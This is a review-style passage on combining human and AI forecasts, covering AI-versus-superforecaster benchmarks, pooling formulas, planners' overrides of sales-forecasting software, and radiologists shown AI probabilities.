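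The two groups with the most striking results had only nine people each. Ming did not assign the styles, and the people who reasoned back and forth also scored much higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the habit of taking other people's perspectives, so they might have forecast well anyway. Teammates discussed the same questions with the same model, so their forecasts were not independent, yet the analysis treats each person separately. The timing of forecasts relative to the market also needs tighter control, because later forecasts can benefit from later news.

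Scores among people without AI vary much less than luck alone should produce. Their 95% interval runs from 14.4 to 15.0, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 between individuals. Someone who says 82% on every question and is right 82% of the time averages 14.8, but over ten independent questions that person's score would have a standard deviation of nearly 8. Ming acknowledges that the variation is low and warns that it inflates some of the effect sizes. She also excluded one participant whose Brier score was −0.005, which must be an error because an average of squares cannot be negative.

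No replication has appeared, though Ming is preparing one with the styles defined in advance. Until one appears, the contrast between 31.7 and 3.8 is a hypothesis about how to use an assistant. The share of people who use one well is also uncertain. Worth's *Vivienne Ming wants to make you a cyborg* puts it at 5% of users, but in the pilot it was nine of 42 (21%).

A separate group of 30 people may help explain why the poor assistant helped in the Prolific experiment. Their model asked questions but withheld answers. Those who would otherwise have copied its answers scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI, while those who could copy scored 10.4. This suggests that such users benefit more from the model's number than from encouragement to think. But Ming used a version of the weakest kind of model for this group, and the comparison again relies on styles assigned afterwards.

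### Few of the participants were experts

Most participants in these experiments were online workers, students and local residents rather than experts, and many had probably never made a numerical forecast on such subjects. People like these have more to gain from a rough number than an analyst who already knows the usual range.

Later accounts of the Prolific study can be misleading about who took part. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) reports that language models improved "human superforecasting accuracy" by 23%. The figure comes from the study's first version, released in February 2024, which used "superforecasting" to describe the good assistant's prompt, not the people using it.

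Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that language models had influenced more experienced forecasters, the users of the forecasting site Metaculus. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, Spiro compared the community's forecasts on either side of the launch, using the model

$$\text{shift} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\text{outcome} - \text{earlier forecast}) + \beta_2(\text{AI forecast} - \text{earlier forecast})$$

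The second term accounts for the community learning more about the outcome, and the third measures any additional pull towards the AI's answer. That pull was 0.023, or about 2% of the distance, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073. It may well have been zero, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The design also makes an effect hard to detect. The later forecasts start in February 2023, when few people can have used chatbots for forecasting, and the AI forecasts came from models released afterwards. Those models had Brier scores between 0.161 and 0.183, against 0.084 for the community, so experienced forecasters would have had good reason to give their advice little weight. That reason is weaker now that the best AI systems come close to professional forecasters (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

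## Combining human forecasts with AI forecasts of similar accuracy

In most of the experiments with language-model assistants, either the people or the AI was clearly more accurate. By the second half of 2026, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters were about equally accurate on standard questions, so a team that has both can no longer settle a disagreement by choosing the forecaster with the better record.

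### The evidence for parity

In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. A one-sided test for a difference in accuracy between this system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These values are too high to establish a difference in accuracy, but they don't rule one out.

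According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, half of a system's score comes from questions generated from data series, such as share prices, and half from questions on prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI has an obvious advantage on the data-series questions because it can look up a lot of data quickly. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market half, which no AI had done before.

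ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them to an index:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier}}\right)$$

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, compares forecasters on an accuracy index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, an ordinary human forecast 62.8 and language models without special tuning just over 61.

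Metaculus compares human and AI forecasts more directly by having ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. On a yes-or-no question, one team's lead is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the other team gave.

| Season | Professionals' average lead (points per question) | Statistically significant |
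|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

A 20-point lead is like one team putting 70% on an event that happens when the other team put 57% on it, and a 0.26-point lead is like 70% against 69.8%. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, so if the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. That p-value also implies a 95% interval of about six points either side of the result, which is compatible with either team leading by several points. The spring result was more precise, and Metaculus gives an interval from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots.

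A well-chosen group of bots is about as accurate as the professionals, but AI forecasters in general are not. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points in the summer. Four of the ten professionals also ranked above every individual bot.

An AI won the summer Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, and was the first AI to win one of these seasonal cups, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Bots had held five of the top ten places in late August, but de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. He works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, so this caution runs against his interest.

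### Objections to the ForecastBench result

In *Not So Fast* (July 2026), Good Judgment objects that the institute compared current AI systems with a human baseline from July 2024. It also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are normally part of their method. Good Judgment's commercial interest in superforecasting is a reason for caution here too, but the institute itself concedes that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. The objection about working alone is only partly right, because the benchmark uses the superforecasters' median forecast, which gives them the benefit of pooling but not of discussion.

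A separate Good Judgment article, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, quotes a forecaster who points out that the institute tests many AI systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human score by chance. Good Judgment's further claim that professionals lead the bots on Metaculus "by a large margin" no longer fits the 2026 results.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. According to its written reasoning for one meeting, the system relied heavily on market-based indicators. Superforecasters put a cut in September 2025 at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. This single success is weak evidence of better judgement. Raising a forecast from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by 0.006 if the cut happens and worsens it by 0.154 if it doesn't, so a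 forecaster needs many such successes to show that the extra confidence was justified.

*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), examines how far ForecastBench entrants improve on the market. For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the price from ten days before forecasts are due. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better.

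That is a harsh standard, because Dominus used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one entrants saw. A fairer standard is copying the price entrants saw, which would have scored 70.93 on the index for market questions. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters are the most likely exceptions. Both beat even the newer price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus did not correct these two tests for the other 525, which is reasonable because other people had already singled out both entrants. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003. ForecastBench's adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173, compared with −0.0220 for Cassi's system. The two entrants never answered the same questions, so this comparison assumes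 that beating the market by a given margin was equally hard in 2024 and 2026. To check part of this assumption, Dominus adjusted for how close each price was to 0 or 100%, and the superforecasters' score hardly changed.

ForecastBench index scores from different dates are not comparable. In April 2026, Good Judgment reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI scored 75.8. By August, superforecasters scored 75.6 and the best AI scored 76.6. The superforecasters' score fell 4.7 points even though their forecasts, which date from 2024, had not changed. It fell because ForecastBench adds back the market's average error across all questions before converting scores to the index, and that average had risen.

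A new round of superforecaster predictions would settle much of this dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute planned one for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

AI may also not match human forecasters on other kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts Alexander spoke to in November thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters on these questions, and the institute was preparing a new test.

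### Moving part of the way towards a second forecast

Dominus's figures also matter for anyone who wants a second opinion. An AI that stays close to the market price may be very accurate and still add nothing for a forecaster who has already seen the price. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, separate these two properties. They ask how much a model's forecast improves one that a team already has, using the pooled forecast

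$$h = g + \lambda(f - g)$$

where *g* is the existing forecast, *f* the model's forecast and *λ* the share of the distance that the team moves from one towards the other.

Suppose a prediction market gives a 70% chance of an interest-rate cut and a model gives 55%. If the team moves 30% of the way from the market's forecast to the model's, the pooled forecast is 0.70 + 0.3 × (0.55 − 0.70) = 0.655. The Brier scores are as follows.

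| Forecast | Rates are cut | Rates are not cut |
|---|---|---|
| Market, 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Model, 0.55 | 0.203 | 0.303 |
| Pooled, 0.655 | 0.119 | 0.429 |

Pooling worsens the score by 0.029 if the cut happens and improves it by 0.061 if it does not. It therefore improves the score on average if the true chance of a cut is below 67.75%, the midpoint between the original forecast of 70% and the pooled forecast of 65.5%.

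Suppose the team faces many questions with these same two forecasts, and the event happens 64% of the time. The market's forecast of 70% is 6 points too high and the model's 55% is 9 points too low, so the market has the better average Brier score, 0.2340 against 0.2385. The pooled forecast beats both, with a score of 0.2306, because the model pulls the market's overestimate down. If the event happened 75% of the time instead, the market's forecast would be too low, and any move towards the model would make it worse.

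To extend this to questions with different forecasts, let *d* = *f* − *g* be the disagreement and *e* = *g* − *y* the error of the existing forecast, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The expected Brier score of the pooled forecast is

$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[e^2] + 2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[de] + \lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}[d^2]$$

The first term is the score of the existing forecast alone. The last term is never negative, so moving towards the model can help only if the average of *de* is negative. This happens when the model tends to be lower than the existing forecast where that forecast is too high, and higher where it is too low. The best share to move and the resulting gain are

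$$\lambda^* = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[de]}{\mathbb{E}[d^2]}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[de]^2}{\mathbb{E}[d^2]}$$

If the model's disagreement with the existing forecast is unrelated to that forecast's errors, the best share for the model is zero, however large the disagreement is. The model does not have to be more accurate than the existing forecast to improve it, as the example with 64% shows.

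### What the formula gives at parity

The same algebra gives a simple answer when the two sources are equally accurate. Adopting the model's forecast outright is the case *λ* = 1. If that scores the same as keeping the existing forecast, the last two terms of the equation must cancel, so the average of *de* is minus half the average of *d*². For any share *λ*, the gain is then

$$\text{gain at parity} = \lambda(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]$$

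Combining two equally accurate forecasts improves the Brier score most when they get equal weight (*λ* = ½). The improvement is then a quarter of their mean squared disagreement. If the forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points (as a root mean square), averaging them lowers the Brier score by 0.0056. If they differ by 5 points, averaging lowers it by 0.0006. From a starting score of 0.1, these are improvements of about 6% and less than 1%.

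Forecasters can get much of the benefit of combining forecasts without giving the AI exactly the right weight. In the *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* experiment, people moved on average 41% of the way towards the AI's number, which would achieve 97% of the possible gain if the two were equally accurate. The 14% weight that SAGE's volunteers gave the machine would achieve 48%, provided they moved by the same share on every question.

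The gain from averaging depends on the square of the gap between the two forecasts, so large disagreements account for most of it. Suppose the human and the AI differ by 5 points on 80% of questions and by 25 points on the other 20%. The large gaps then supply 86% of the mean squared disagreement. A system that flagged only those questions and averaged the two forecasts would capture 86% of the gain from averaging everywhere, as long as the two sources were equally accurate on the flagged questions as well as overall. This is a good argument for flagging questions where the forecasts differ widely. In the first example of the analyst and the central bank, averaging 80% and 45% gives 62.5% without a review, so a review is worthwhile only if it produces a better forecast than that.

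Neither averaging human and AI forecasts nor reviewing cases where they disagree catches errors that both make. Such errors seem to be common in forecasts of AI progress. According to Alexander, both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one.

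### Weaker models that improved stronger forecasts

Tiwari and colleagues tested pooling on 4,974 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Each already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a set of statistical models. Four openly available language models from OpenAI and Meta then forecast the same questions without web search or access to the existing forecasts. To limit the risk that an answer was in a model's training data, the researchers used only questions dated at least 31 days after that data ended.

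For each source of existing forecasts, the method used resolved questions to learn how much weight to give each model. Weights learned from only a few questions could be erratic, so the method mixed them with weights learned from all sources together. After *n* resolved questions, the source's own weights made up *n*/(*n* + 50) of the mix, which is half after 50 questions. The method then recalibrated the pooled forecast.

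The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, which was 24.94% higher (worse) than the existing forecasts' 0.0757. Yet pooling AI forecasts with the existing ones lowered the existing forecasts' score by 3.35%, to 0.0732 (95% interval for the improvement 1.80% to 4.90%). The researchers had recalibrated the existing forecasts before calculating the 0.0757 score, so the improvement does not come just from correcting over- or underconfidence in them.

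The gain varied greatly with the source of the existing forecast. The table shows the five largest sources.

| Existing forecast | Questions | Brier score | Pooled with the models | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (real-money market) | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.6% |
| Manifold (play-money market) | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 5.1% |
| Crowd forecasts from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | 5.2% |
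| INFER (forecasting site) | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 6.7% |
| Statistical models of US economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | 4.7% |

The improvement on Polymarket was not statistically significant, and neither were those for the four smaller sources. Among markets and crowds, the models also deserved less weight where more people had taken part. Their combined weight averaged 20% in the quarter of questions with the least participation and 3% in the quarter with the most. In SAGE's simulations, models similarly helped more when fewer people had answered. A large crowd has probably already used most of what a model could add, although Tiwari and colleagues observed the association between participation and weight without varying crowd size.

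The result is less certain for newer questions. On 1,173 questions set aside from late February 2026 onwards, the gain was 0.0023, nearly as large as the 0.0025 in the main test. But its 95% interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, so the true gain could have been zero. The researchers estimate that they would have needed nearly twice as many separate events to confirm the gain reliably.

The models' stated confidence was no better than guessing at predicting when a model would beat the existing forecast, with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.50, where guessing gives 0.5. The size of the disagreement did somewhat better, at 0.59, and an estimate trained on past results, using several such signs, reached 0.68. For a flagging system, a record of past forecasts and outcomes is therefore likely to be a better guide to a model's reliability than the model's own confidence.

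All four models were much weaker than the systems that now match superforecasters, and they had no access to news. Stronger models might add more to human forecasts because they know more, or less because they use the same news and market prices as the human forecasters. We can't tell from this experiment which effect would be larger.

### Why the AI should forecast first

In a further test on the same questions, Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the existing forecast before asking for their own. The models became more accurate, with their Brier score falling from 0.1017 to 0.0979, but the measured value of combining them with the existing forecast fell by 53%, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The average gap between the two forecasts shrank from 12.6 points to 7.2, and their correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.84. The models had probably copied part of the existing forecast, which the team already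 had. A team that chose between the two versions by accuracy alone would therefore pick the less useful second opinion.

In an earlier study, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their own forecasts. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but simply averaging each model's original forecast with the human median was more accurate still. Both models are long out of date, but the 2026 study found a similar result with four newer ones.

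When ForecastBench's own baseline models were given the market price for a question, their adjustments made it less accurate on average. Dominus calculates that the models score 51.5 on market questions without the price, little better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93.

The AI should forecast before seeing the experts' forecasts, just as experts should record theirs before seeing the AI's. If the AI first sees an analyst's forecast of 80%, it may answer 70% instead of 45%. Her forecast then passes without a flag, and the agreement looks like independent support. Withholding her number from the AI isn't always enough, because both may have started from the same market price. A team could then ask the AI for a forecast made without access to market prices, though it will be less accurate on its own.

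### Superforecasters with current AI

None of the 2026 contests and studies described above compared superforecasters using a current AI system with superforecasters working without one. According to the formula for parity, such a test would have to measure how far superforecasters and the AI system typically differ when they forecast independently. ForecastBench's results can't be used to calculate this difference, because its superforecasters and current AI systems answered different questions. Good Judgment uses AI throughout its work and keeps people involved in every client forecast. It says that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in this work, but it describes the sample as small and gives no scores.

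The comparison is also becoming harder. De Neufville writes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. A new human baseline may therefore include help from AI unless the organisers forbid it. Forecasters who consult the same models that later provide their second opinion will also tend to agree with those models more often, so pooling the forecasts will improve accuracy less.

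## Expert adjustments to computer-generated sales forecasts

In sales planning, the software usually forecasts first, and a planner who has seen its forecast decides whether to override it. This usually leaves no separate human forecast to compare with the software's, so the judgement to flag for review is the override. A company that keeps the original forecast, the changed forecast and the eventual sales can check whether each override made the forecast more accurate.

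### The monthly planning cycle

In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) observed how three manufacturers forecast sales each month and how a retailer did so each week. At the start of each period, software projects each product's sales from its past sales, typically with a form of exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which recent sales count most. Staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production then review these projections, usually in a meeting. They bring promotion plans, weather forecasts and stock records, and agree on a final forecast.

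Adjusting forecasts takes a lot of time. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, using about 80 hours of managers' time. The food manufacturer changed 91% of its software's forecasts. The retailer's four forecasters changed only about 8%, but they had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts that come up early, before they get tired.

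### Forecast value added

Forecast value added (FVA) is the error of the software's forecast minus the error after adjustment. If *s* is the software's forecast, *f* the final forecast and *y* the actual sales, then

$$\text{FVA} = |s - y| - |f - y|$$

A positive value means that the override helped. Here are two invented examples, in units sold.

| Reason for the override | Software | Final forecast | Actual sales | Software's error | Final error | FVA |
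|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promotion the software doesn't know about | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,350 | 350 | 50 | +300 |
| A salesperson's hunch | 1,000 | 1,080 | 950 | 50 | 130 | −80 |

Companies usually divide each error by actual sales so that they can average errors across products with different sales volumes. By this measure, the first override cuts the error from 25.9% to 3.7%, and the second raises it from 5.3% to 13.7%.

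An upward override helps exactly when sales end up above the midpoint between the two forecasts, which is 1,200 in the first example. A planner who adjusts in the right direction therefore still makes the forecast worse if the change is more than twice as large as necessary, while a change in the right direction that is too small always improves it.

Companies also use FVA to compare whole steps of the forecasting process. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, gives an example in which accuracy (100% minus the average percentage error) is 60% for a naive forecast, 65% for the software's forecast and 62% for the adjusted forecast. The software raises accuracy by five points, and the planners' adjustments then lower it by three. Managers who compared only the first and last figures would see a gain of two points and might credit the planners with it.

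Planners can calculate FVA only after the sales figures arrive, which is too late to flag an adjustment for review. The flag has to be based on what is known when the planner makes the change, such as its size, direction and reason. The same review mentions a machine-learning method that picks out the forecasts most likely to benefit from adjustment and suggests a range for the change.

### Results from four companies

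*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the four-company study, covers more than 60,000 forecasts. Adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four companies, and small changes and upward changes did worst. The 2006 working paper gives these figures for the forecasts that planners changed.

| Overrides | Number | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
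|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

At the manufacturers, downward overrides reduced the mean error by 20.3 percentage points and upward ones increased it by 10.5, for an average improvement of 3.6 points. But upward overrides lowered the median error, so a minority of very bad ones must have caused the increase in the mean.

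Part of this contrast comes from how percentage errors are calculated. A forecast of 200 when sales are 100 is a 100% error, but a forecast of 100 when sales are 200 is a 50% error. Failed upward overrides therefore tend to produce larger percentage errors than failed downward ones. But upward overrides were also less likely to be in the right direction, and that comparison doesn't depend on percentage errors.

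| Share of overrides in the right direction | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% |

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the effect of an adjustment's size to the risk to the planner. A large change that goes wrong may attract the attention of senior managers, so planners make one only with good reason. They often make small changes in response to random movements in the sales graph, or as a compromise when the information is doubtful. Some planners seem to make small changes just to show they are doing their job.

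The researchers blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing, for the errors in upward changes. At the manufacturers, upward changes in the wrong direction added an average of 44 points to the error, compared with 11 for downward ones. The researchers found no evidence that planners had merely expected the effects of promotions too early.

Fildes and Goodwin also write that a ban on upward overrides would have increased the manufacturers' improvement from 3.6 points to more than 20. The 20-point figure seems to be the average for downward overrides alone. Averaged over all 7,405 overrides, the improvement would have been about 9 points.

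Given these results, a disagreement trigger that flagged the overrides furthest from the software's forecast would send back the ones most likely to be in the right direction. Small overrides are in the wrong direction more often, but each one can do little damage. Fildes and colleagues tested several remedies on later data they had set aside, which contained 639 upward and 720 downward overrides from the manufacturers.

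| Forecast | Mean error, upward | Mean error, downward |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 32.3% | 52.6% |
| Planners' overrides | 42.5% | 29.8% |
| Without the smaller half of overrides | 45.1% | 36.0% |
| Every override halved | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Without half of the wrong-direction overrides | 35.0% | 28.6% |
| Overrides reweighted by a formula | 32.9% | 28.6% |

Dropping the smaller half of the overrides increased the mean error for both upward and downward overrides. Halving every override, a version of the "50% model and 50% manager" rule, improved upward overrides but lost most of the benefit of downward ones. The fifth row shows only what better information might achieve, since nobody knows in advance which overrides are in the wrong direction.

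The formula in the last row used each company's past results to weight the software's forecast and the planner's change. It removed nearly all the harm from upward overrides and kept the benefit of downward ones. But planners who know a formula will correct their numbers may put less effort into them, or exaggerate their changes to compensate.

### When a forecast is really a stock decision

The retailer's results look terrible partly because its forecasters were estimating the stock needed to cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than expected sales. If the software predicted demand for 500 units, they might enter 550. Percentage errors are an unfair test of such a number. It was still a bad practice, because the forecasters called these numbers forecasts, and other managers could easily have read them as expected sales. The retailer had also never worked out how much extra stock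 was worth holding.

*Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports experiments with 313 people in Australia and the Netherlands, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters. Participants tended to forecast too much demand during promotions when the company's target for avoiding empty shelves was high. If planners were asked for expected demand and the stock to hold as separate numbers, a flagging system could check the demand forecast without penalising them for being cautious about stock.

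### Software that forbids small changes or warns against them

Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011), in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, tested two ways of preventing needless overrides. They recruited 130 business students in Sydney, many of whom had industrial training. Each student forecast one product's sales for 41 months, with the software's forecast on the screen. Nine months had a promotion that the software's forecast did not account for, and the screen showed how much similar promotions had added to sales. Seven other months had only rumours and managers' hunches. The remaining 25 had no special news.

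The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. In one, the software refused any change of 31 units or less, or 51 units or less if the product's sales were erratic. In another, when students tried to change a forecast for a month without a promotion, the software warned them that this would probably reduce accuracy. When they left a forecast unchanged for a month with a promotion, it advised them to consider changing it. Students could dismiss either message with a click. The third group had neither bans nor messages.

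Many students got round the ban by making a larger change. They did this after about 90 of the roughly 169 refusals implied by the reported percentages. In months with no special news, 93% of these larger changes reduced accuracy. The ban also discouraged useful changes. Students who faced it tried to adjust 65% of the forecasts for promotion months, compared with 76% in the group without safeguards.

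Students went ahead with 77% of the changes that the software warned against, and followed 48% of its suggestions to consider a change.

The table shows the average percentage error, measured against underlying demand before the researchers added random noise.

| Months | Software alone | No safeguards | Ban | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special news (25) | 19.6% | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% |
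| Rumours (7) | 22.4% | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| Promotion (9) | 30.2% | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% |
| All 41 | 22.4% | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% |

Forecasts were significantly less accurate with the ban than with no safeguards, and the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy. But if the group without safeguards had changed forecasts only in promotion months, its average error would have been about 20.8%, lower than the software's 22.4% and the 23.4% it actually had. The students' overrides improved accuracy in the nine months when they had solid information and reduced it in the other 32.

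Neither safeguard saved time. Students thought company forecasters would find the ban more acceptable than the warnings, rating them 3.35 and 2.85 out of 5. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that people may resent unrequested challenges to their decisions, and that a terse warning has less influence than a vivid rumour. The students had no money at stake and no boss, so the results may not apply directly to companies. A planner, for example, might find it even harder to ignore a rumour from a senior manager.

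Asking planners for a reason may work better. Goodwin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who had to give reasons made fewer unnecessary changes without making fewer useful ones. Even asking "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" reduced unnecessary changes. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Recording reasons would also help a company learn which kinds of override tend to fail, which it would need to know to set up a predicted-error trigger.

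### When planners' knowledge improves accuracy

The case for overrides is that planners know about things missing from past sales data, such as next month's promotion, a strike at a supplier or a competitor's shortage. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises Blattberg and Hoch's study of five companies, in which managers' forecasts explained on average 25% of the variation that the models left unexplained. That is a lot of extra information, but these companies combined the two forecasts instead of letting managers adjust the model's.

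Whether expert adjustments help depends on what the software leaves out. According to *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024), a 2013 study by Trapero and colleagues found that adjustments can improve forecasts for promotions, particularly when the model doesn't include them. Fahimnia and colleagues add that the adjustments in that study were often too large. They also describe an experiment in which giving people statistical forecasts that already included the effects of promotions almost eliminated their biases and cut their random error by 20%. If the forecast already includes a promotion, a planner who raises it for the same promotion counts the effect twice.

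The largest recent analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while large downward ones were particularly helpful. There was only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024), a talk on the same data, mentions a large error in the previous forecast as one thing that can prompt an adjustment. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for planners' usual bias improved them, as the formula did in the four-company study.

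Results also vary widely between companies, so a company can't assume that its own planners are near the average. Fahimnia and colleagues quote an earlier version of the analysis, in which the figure for improved accuracy ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across datasets. These figures appear to be the percentage of products for which accuracy improved.

Planners don't necessarily use their private information well, and the same is true of doctors who know a patient's history. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own information was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable.

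Planners may also be responding to pressure. In a retailer study described in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, a model recommended which products to stock, and managers could overrule it. Their discretion helped when the model had little sales history or conditions were uncertain. But 37% of their changes for independently owned stores were downward, in line with the owners' preferences, compared with 7% for the company's own stores. These changes made decisions worse, because managers often left out products that would probably have sold. This is an exception to the pattern that downward changes do better, so a rule that flags only upward overrides could fail in another company.

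### Accuracy and profit

An override can raise profit even if it makes the forecast less accurate. Suppose each unit sold earns $10 and each unit left over costs $2. The software forecasts 100, the planner raises this to 120, and customers want 108. The error grows from 8 units to 12, so FVA is −4. But the shop earns $1,056 if it stocks 120 units and $1,000 if it stocks 100.

In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) describe a large field experiment at a car-parts chain where staff could override the forecasts that fed a stock-management algorithm. The data covered 17,476 products and 24 of the staff who managed them. Overrides increased profit by an average of 4.92% compared with automation alone, though the benefit depended on a product's profit margin, its age and the size of its supplier. The researchers also found that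 better forecasts do not necessarily bring higher profits.

This experiment is stronger evidence for overrides than any of the accuracy comparisons, because it compared business results with and without overrides. But it covers only one chain, and it doesn't mean that every override was worthwhile. A company that flagged overrides by FVA alone might still discourage some profitable ones.

### Overriding AI forecasts

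Planners seem to treat AI forecasts differently from those of older software. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau et al., 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional model with an AI system. Planners at the retailer made larger changes to the AI's forecasts than to the traditional model's. In both the experiments and the retailer data, people reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from an AI, and made smaller changes as the forecasts improved.

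Other things may have changed at the retailer along with the software, but they can't explain the stronger reaction in the laboratory. McKinley and colleagues think people expect more of AI and so are more disappointed when it fails. Larger changes can be justified, since a bad forecast needs a larger correction. But a company that flags overrides above a fixed size should expect more flags after switching to AI, even if the quality of its planners' information hasn't changed.

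Some overrides serve purposes other than predicting sales. In *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025) analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a Central European bakery chain and interviewed people there. Workers deliberately overruled the AI, partly because they had local and sensory information that it lacked, and partly for reasons of craft unrelated to economic efficiency. Forecast value added (FVA) can measure whether the first kind of override improved the forecast, but it would count the second kind as a mistake whenever sales fell short.

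Language models may also take over the adjustments. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that revises a statistical forecast within set limits and must support each change with evidence. A company could score these revisions by FVA, as it scores a planner's, and would have the record of reasons that the four companies failed to keep.

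## Radiologists who were shown AI probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports expert judgements made with and without a machine's answer. Sales-planning records seldom contain both kinds. In the study, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various findings on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The study first appeared in 2023, and its August 2026 revision changes some figures slightly but not the conclusions.

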